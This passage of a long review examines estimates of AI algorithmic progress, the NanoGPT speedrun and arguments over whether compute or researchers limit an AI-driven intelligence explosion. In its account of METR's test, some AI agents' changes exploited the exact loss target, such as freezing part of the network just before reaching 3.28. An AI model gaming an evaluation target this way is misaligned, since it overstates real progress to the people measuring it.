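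The finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs is more credible than any particular estimate of how much better. Speech recognition researchers also found this in 2021, and the short texts in these experiments probably favored the LSTM. But developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

### Progress of 63% a year, or none

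If a gain depends on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on the older model chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design each year with more compute but no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. Its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2 times, so that comparison shows no progress.

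The 63% is a saving only for developers who would otherwise have trained a giant LSTM, and no developer would have done that. A developer estimating how much next year's methods will save needs to compare them with this year's methods, and a long record of gains over LSTMs does not provide that comparison.

The halving time of eight months may therefore largely reflect growth in compute. Later studies have not resolved the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across many tests and estimates an efficiency gain of about 5 times a year for Meta's Llama models. It also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to check this.

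### Better data or better models?

The halving time also includes improvements in training data. Gundlach and colleagues used one dataset throughout, but they note that newer datasets could have a larger effect than the factor of 3 they took from earlier work, citing a September 2026 experiment by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han.

Patel and Han chose a published training recipe (the model's design, optimizer and training settings) and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest came from OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest drew on a scrape of the whole web, which a trained classifier had filtered for useful pages.

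A model's loss depends on the text it trained on, so Patel and Han compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but changing both together raised efficiency only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate gains overlap, as they do for the transformer's components.

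Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected training data. The largest models need so much text that their developers can't discard most of it. Much of the work on recipes also made large runs possible by keeping training stable or reducing memory use, which brings little benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

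The choice of tests affected the ranking too. A dataset that included scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did worse than the pages from Reddit, probably because the tests asked about ordinary English prose. Patel and Han expect that programming tests would have given very different numbers. They also carefully adjusted only the learning rate, although other settings can change the result.

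### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, removes several of these complications by fixing the hardware, the data and the target. Participants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text using eight H100s. They may change almost anything else, including the model's design, the optimizer and the kernels.

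METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the contest in April 2026 and found that 36 people had set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Most of the speedup came in the first eight months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, when participants began a three-month run that cut it by another 20%.

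A 31-fold gain in under two years works out to about 6.5-fold a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing techniques. METR sorted the records by where the idea came from. Techniques that participants took directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold gain, techniques they adapted produced a 3.0-fold gain, and ideas they invented for the speedrun produced a 1.6-fold gain. One 30% speedup came mainly from switching to a new PyTorch feature for attention. The invented ideas include the optimizer Muon, which Moonshot AI later used to train Kimi K2.

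Hans Gundlach separately used AI tools to estimate how much arithmetic the record-setting programs did. Nearly all the time saved since 2024 came from doing fewer FLOP, while running the arithmetic faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The starting program already used FlashAttention, fused kernels and PyTorch's compiler, so it left little of the chip idle.

Software plays a larger role when progress is measured from the original GPT-2 of 2019. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill, one of its researchers, that training to GPT-2's level had become 707 times faster on the same hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as a simple measure of algorithmic progress. If the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, as both Whitfill and Gundlach found, the total reduction over seven years would be a factor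 of 27 to 41. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 would come from doing the arithmetic faster.

Gundlach's comparison for a larger version of GPT-2 gives a much smaller figure. Training it cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $672 in 2024. He attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer FLOP, which leaves a little over 2 for better use of the chip. His inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four. Part of the disagreement is probably also about what counts as hardware and what counts as software. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers makes a program faster on a given H100, so Whitfill counts it as a software gain. The same switch doesn't count as a software gain if one compares the 16-bit speeds of an old chip and a new one.

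### What a 1% improvement costs

The speedrun also gives a rough price for algorithmic progress. In July 2026, METR estimated that a 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based its estimates on interviews with two of the most active participants and a language model's analysis of the code. The earliest records cost only about $200 per 1% cut, because participants used techniques that others had already paid to develop.

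METR then gave six AI models five days and up to $10,000 each for computing and model use to improve on the 78th record. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when METR repeated the timings. At $2,500 per 1%, it would have cost people about $3,750 to match Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,500 to match GPT-5.5.

METR summarizes such comparisons with an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same speedup. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The six horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, but they depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speedup takes $10,000 of human work instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon rises from $3,300 to $14,400.

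Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of those experiments. Running fewer would have cut costs but probably not produced a much faster program. The contest's maintainer would have rejected some of the changes, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28, because they exploited the exact target. He would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

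Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger effort on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer. Over two weeks, agents did about 10,000 runs and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They used 14,000 H200-hours, which would cost $28,000 at $2 an hour, though the company's actual cost was lower because it had idle chips. Both tests predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

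Even the expensive results could pay for themselves if they worked on large models. In the earlier example of 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days, a 1% saving is worth $4.3 million. Muon carried over from the speedrun to models thousands of times larger, but a setting tuned for one small model and one target often won't.

### From 1.1 to 300 times a year

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that developers have found a steady supply of better algorithms. He estimates that, apart from the correction of Kaplan's advice, all improvements to the core learning method since the transformer probably raised efficiency less than 10 times from 2018 to 2026, or less than about 30% a year. Byrnes has never trained a language model, but the small gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support his view.

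He also argues that gains from better kernels and number formats can't keep multiplying, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip and no number can be shorter than one bit. The gains can seem to keep multiplying if analysts count the same one twice. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because communication is slower, and then writes better software to return to 60%. The new software is 1.5 times as fast as the old, but an analyst who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilization would count that gain twice by also including it in algorithmic progress.

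For example, comparing an A100 running FlashAttention-2 with an H100 running FlashAttention-3 would make the entire speedup look like a hardware gain, even though H100 owners got less than half of it until FlashAttention-3 came out.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the chip and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but the 8 for data is in line with Patel and Han's later measurement of 12.

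Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, accepts several such criticisms in a review for Epoch AI but still thinks progress is fast. The published estimates he collected put the yearly efficiency gain anywhere from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. One method compares pairs of models with similar abilities, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

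Ho also describes a possible bias in his 2024 result. The fit assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If those with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can misattribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho's own best guess is that training becomes 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes post-training, which most others barely cover. At that rate, training would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that changes in architecture could explain so much, and points to better data, including text generated by other models. DistilBERT, a small model trained on BERT's outputs, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training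 compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2018–2026 | Better learning methods after the transformer | about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Recipes and data, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6× |
| Whitfill and Gundlach, 2019–2026 | FLOP needed to match GPT-2 | 1.6–1.7× |
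| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Gain over an LSTM, with growing compute and no better data | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Training on text, including better data | 2.7× |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The lower figures describe small training runs or leave out the transformer. The higher ones include the benefit of larger budgets, and the highest also includes gains from post-training and learning from other models. A forecaster who uses the figure of 10 times a year in the last row and adds a separate allowance for better data would count the gains from data twice.

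### Do algorithms outpace hardware?

Ho and colleagues compared their halving time of eight months with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Over a decade, these rates imply a 22,000-fold improvement in algorithms and a 32-fold improvement in hardware. For a developer who kept training the largest models of the day, algorithms probably improved faster than hardware, since even the lower estimate of 3,360-fold is far above 32.

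AI chips have improved faster than Moore's law, however. Peak speed rose about 250-fold from NVIDIA's K20X in 2012 to the H100 in 2022, including the gain from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic gains were only about 20-fold for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, so people training small models gained more from chips than from algorithms. If compute per run grew a million-fold while chips became 250 times faster, the remaining factor of roughly 4,000 came mostly from using more chips and running them for longer.

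Compute-equivalent gain also doesn't account for how well a method suits the chip. It counts a FLOP in an LSTM as equal to a FLOP in a transformer, although in the earlier example of a single long text, parallel training made the same arithmetic 300 times faster. The largest algorithmic gain on record therefore also came with better use of parallel hardware, which the reconstruction's figure of 352 times doesn't include. FlashAttention counts as a small loss by this measure because it does slightly more arithmetic than the method it replaced.

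The past rate of algorithmic progress can't tell us how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that this progress has depended on continued growth in compute, which shortages of power or money could slow. If most of the gain depends on scale, a halt in compute growth would stop much of the measured progress, even if researchers had as many good ideas as before. Gains from better data may depend less on scale, but nobody has measured them at the size of the largest models.

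A new design with a better scaling exponent could restart the gains, but small experiments might not show its advantage. If the fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer also hold for tiny runs, they cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM would have looked better below that point.

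## AI laboratories' research: short of compute or of researchers

Researchers test most ideas for better algorithms by training models with them, and OpenAI spends far more on these tests than on training the models it releases. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million, or 10% of the research and development total.

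The other 90% paid for smaller training runs, synthetic training data, basic research, and models that were never released. Developers use the smaller runs to find out whether a new idea still helps at a larger size before they start a run that will occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

These figures are rough. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of 2024 is a projection. Epoch AI also had to estimate the cost of each run, and it assumed that GPT-4.5's used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. But even at the top of both ranges and $3 an hour per chip, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of the research total.

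Two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million research compute budget and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. A company behind the leaders can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. All these shares are of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP, because chips sit idle more often between short or failed jobs.

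OpenAI's research compute bill was due to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That doesn't prove that compute limits progress, because more or better researchers might learn as much from fewer experiments. Whether compute or researchers are the limit matters because AI models have started to do research work, and a company can start another thousand copies of a model much faster than the chip industry can build another data center.

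### A formula with two inputs

Economists often describe such a problem with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is the compute for experiments, and L is research labor, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters at present, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

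Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the most research for its money raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, meaning the scarcer input limits how much research the company can do, however much it has of the other.

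If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches that ceiling, α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited number of researchers would speed up progress about 30 times. With ρ = −1, they would only double the pace.

| ρ | σ | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
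| 0 | 1 | 1.41× | 10× | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40× | 6.0× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38× | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33× | 2.0× | 2× |

In the last row, ρ = −1 and the weights are equal, so the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). This is Amdahl's law again, and it gives the speedup of a job when an improvement makes half of its running time L times faster. Negative values of ρ closer to zero describe research that people can partly reorganize around the slow part.

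The ceiling also depends on α. If a laboratory divides its budget to get the most progress per dollar, α equals compute's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models goes to researchers' pay. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

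Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending on compute and researchers. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years, during which compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Compute's share of a company's budget would fall if the company needed the two in nearly fixed proportions, but would rise if it could readily replace researchers with compute, because it would then buy much more compute.

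The share rose, and the first version of the model gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. On that estimate, a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers could keep speeding up its research with the chips it already has.

The second version assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the company's largest models. It therefore uses the number of such experiments a company can afford, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from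 zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also tried different periods, companies and measures, and the two versions always disagreed in the same way. The choice between them therefore decides the answer, and the data are too weak to make that choice. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research each year. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. (Epoch AI's breakdown for the same year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs.)

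A constant error in that ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that drifted over the years could make both estimates wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, which leaves no variation in the quantity whose effect is being estimated. Other inputs are uncertain too, because the headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the model treats all researchers as equally good.

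Whether laboratories are short of compute or of researchers affects how likely a software intelligence explosion is. In such an explosion, AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce more or better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is below 1, fixed compute limits total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off the explosion, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

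### The argument over the bottleneck

Before those estimates existed, Epoch AI argued that the bottleneck could be strong because labor and equipment are often complements in other industries, though it conceded that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. Oberfield and Raval put σ for American manufacturing at about 0.7, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Epoch AI thought that complementarity this strong would stop a software-driven acceleration before algorithms had become ten times as efficient.

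In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that the objection is serious but thinks estimates from factory data are a poor guide. In those data, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies reorganize to use the plentiful input, and long-run data fit a ρ close to zero. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize in days or weeks.

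Factory data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them more skilled. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times. This is only a guess by eight people, but it is relevant because AI researchers might improve in skill as well as number.

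Davidson's most important point is that better algorithms also let experiments need less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. The number of experiments it can run therefore grows during an intelligence explosion.

A skeptic can answer that laboratories won't stay at that level. If they use each gain to train a better model, experiments near the new frontier will take as much compute as before. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn enough from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the laboratory's compute. He also notes that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run.

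Davidson's historical reply is weaker than it looks because many of the gains depended on scale, so larger runs may have produced some of the progress he credits to research. His other reply depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, which varies by idea. For example, a faster kernel gives the same result at any size, but a new architecture may show its advantage only at scale.

Davidson also infers a limit on ρ from the ceiling that the formula puts on the speedup. He finds it implausible that trillions of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every layer of the software. With the equal weights he gives compute and research labor, a ceiling of at least tenfold would rule out any ρ below −0.3, and with it most estimates from other industries. With compute at two thirds of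 the budget, even ρ = −0.2 puts the ceiling below tenfold, so his argument would require a ρ closer to zero. His judgment draws on conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements, and he acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

Finally, the formula assumes that progress needs both inputs, but some routes to better AI may need few large experiments. Developers could, for instance, improve the software around an existing model or have models generate training data. The pace of progress would then depend on the route that compute restricts least.

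Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that better software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware. Forethought published his argument as a rough note, and his range allows that Epoch AI may be right. The two sides disagree more about how far away a ceiling is than about whether one exists.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

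If progress depended on near-frontier experiments, the papers that introduced the techniques used in today's models should describe large experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he estimated how much compute its experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

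Many of the experiments were small. Training all the models for the original transformer paper took a total of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilization could do in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so a short test is enough. Some of these still needed a large cluster. ZeRO, a method for dividing the data held in memory during training among many chips, took a negligible number of FLOP to develop but used hardware capable of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, equivalent to about 50 H100s.

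Barnett then considered what would have happened if everyone's compute had been capped. Researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with at most eight H100s, or with no more FLOP than GPT-2's training used. Such caps might have blocked fewer innovations than this suggests, because researchers short of compute would have designed experiments that needed less of it.

These results support Davidson's view that near-frontier experiments are often unnecessary, but the catalog leaves out much of what laboratories pay for. It counts only the experiments in the published papers, not the earlier failures or the later tests that showed an idea worked in a large model. It also misses whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests these omissions could be large.

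The experiments are also growing. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of FLOP used rose 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If this continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. At 40% utilization and $2 an hour, an experiment of that size would cost about $1.4 million on H100s, which is easy for a large company to afford but far beyond most university groups. Researchers with more chips may simply use them, so the growth doesn't prove that ideas now require more compute.

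Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people at leading AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Eleven named compute as a possible limit on automated research, and five named data. Some of the eleven thought engineers would overcome the limit by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

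Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to find the ideas harder. If they are right, a company could have plenty of AI programmers and still be short of good researchers. Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see unpublished results but also have reasons to believe in their employers' plans, so it isn't obvious whose view deserves more weight. The sample was also small and not random, and most of the 182 people invited did not take part.

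### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for ρ. They ask how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI models improve, and whether that is enough to produce the next improvement. The answer is a chain of elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains an acceleration if

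(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Doubling a model's training compute has typically added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Defining capability as e raised to the index score then gives an elasticity of 6.5.

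The product exceeds 1 only if the middle factor is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research that much more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point, well below 15%.

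The true figure was probably lower than 9% a point. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a fourfold increase in labor doesn't make research four times as fast if compute stays the same. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, it makes research only 1.9 times as fast, or about 4% a point. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so its researchers evidently find them useful.

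The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate, because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, as in Ho's guess for all of training, and research inputs still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to 7%, and 9% would be enough. The threshold would rise to 36% at the 1.6-fold rate that Patel and Han measured for small models. Whether a company is above the threshold can therefore depend on which published estimate is right.

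Even if AI progress did start to accelerate, the acceleration might soon stop. Some parts of AI development have little room to improve. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as fast. They expect AI to help most with work that a program can check easily, and a faster kernel is easier to check than a new architecture. By Amdahl's law, progress would then speed up only briefly, until the other work took up nearly all the resources.

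The opposite is also possible, since laboratories might change what they look for. They may have found so many methods that work best in large runs because they expected to keep getting more compute. If chips became scarce, they would have a stronger reason to look for methods that improve small runs.

### More AI researchers or more capable ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI labor itself runs on chips. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the remaining human work will limit the pace of research. It also has to do each task with less compute, or the same amount of AI labor from a fixed number of chips will be spread over more and more tasks.

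For efficiency, the calculation compares how fast the compute needed for a given AI task has fallen (about 2.5-fold a year) with how fast laboratories have added staff (about 2.4-fold a year). The ratio of the logarithms of the two rates is 1.07, just above the 1 that an explosion requires. For the range of tasks, the calculation uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023. Under the calculation's assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and the ratio is 3.45.

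Both numbers have wide margins of error. With each input drawn at random from a plausible range, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. This figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and assumes that the model is correct, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more useful result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

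The model explicitly excludes the compute used for experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute between Davidson and Epoch AI. This omission probably makes an explosion look easier. In Whitfill and Wu's formula for σ = 1, the returns to research must exceed 1/(1 − γ) for an explosion, where γ is the weight of research compute. If γ is two thirds, the threshold rises from 1 to 3, and returns of 1.07 are far too low. Experiments that need less compute would lower the threshold again, as Davidson argues, but nobody has measured by how much.

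### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labor and compute each research team gets, then compare what the teams achieve. This would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, which is that companies expanded both inputs at once. The experiment would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents instead of people for some of the labor. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

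The managers' answers could show which input is scarcer today, but they would be little help in estimating how far adding researchers alone could speed up progress. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.41 if ρ is 0 and 1.33 if ρ is −1, a difference no manager can judge. With 100 times as many researchers, the factors are 10 and 2. An experiment to distinguish these cases therefore has to change the ratio of labor to compute by a very large factor, which is possible with AI agents but not with people.

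Such a test would measure only what current agents can do with abundant labor, and better agents might make more effective use of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also want a randomized trial of how much research improves when staff get a more capable model. Much of what they ask for requires no experiment, because laboratories already know how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI models. Publishing those figures for several years would replace some of the guesses behind the 15% threshold and the estimate of σ.
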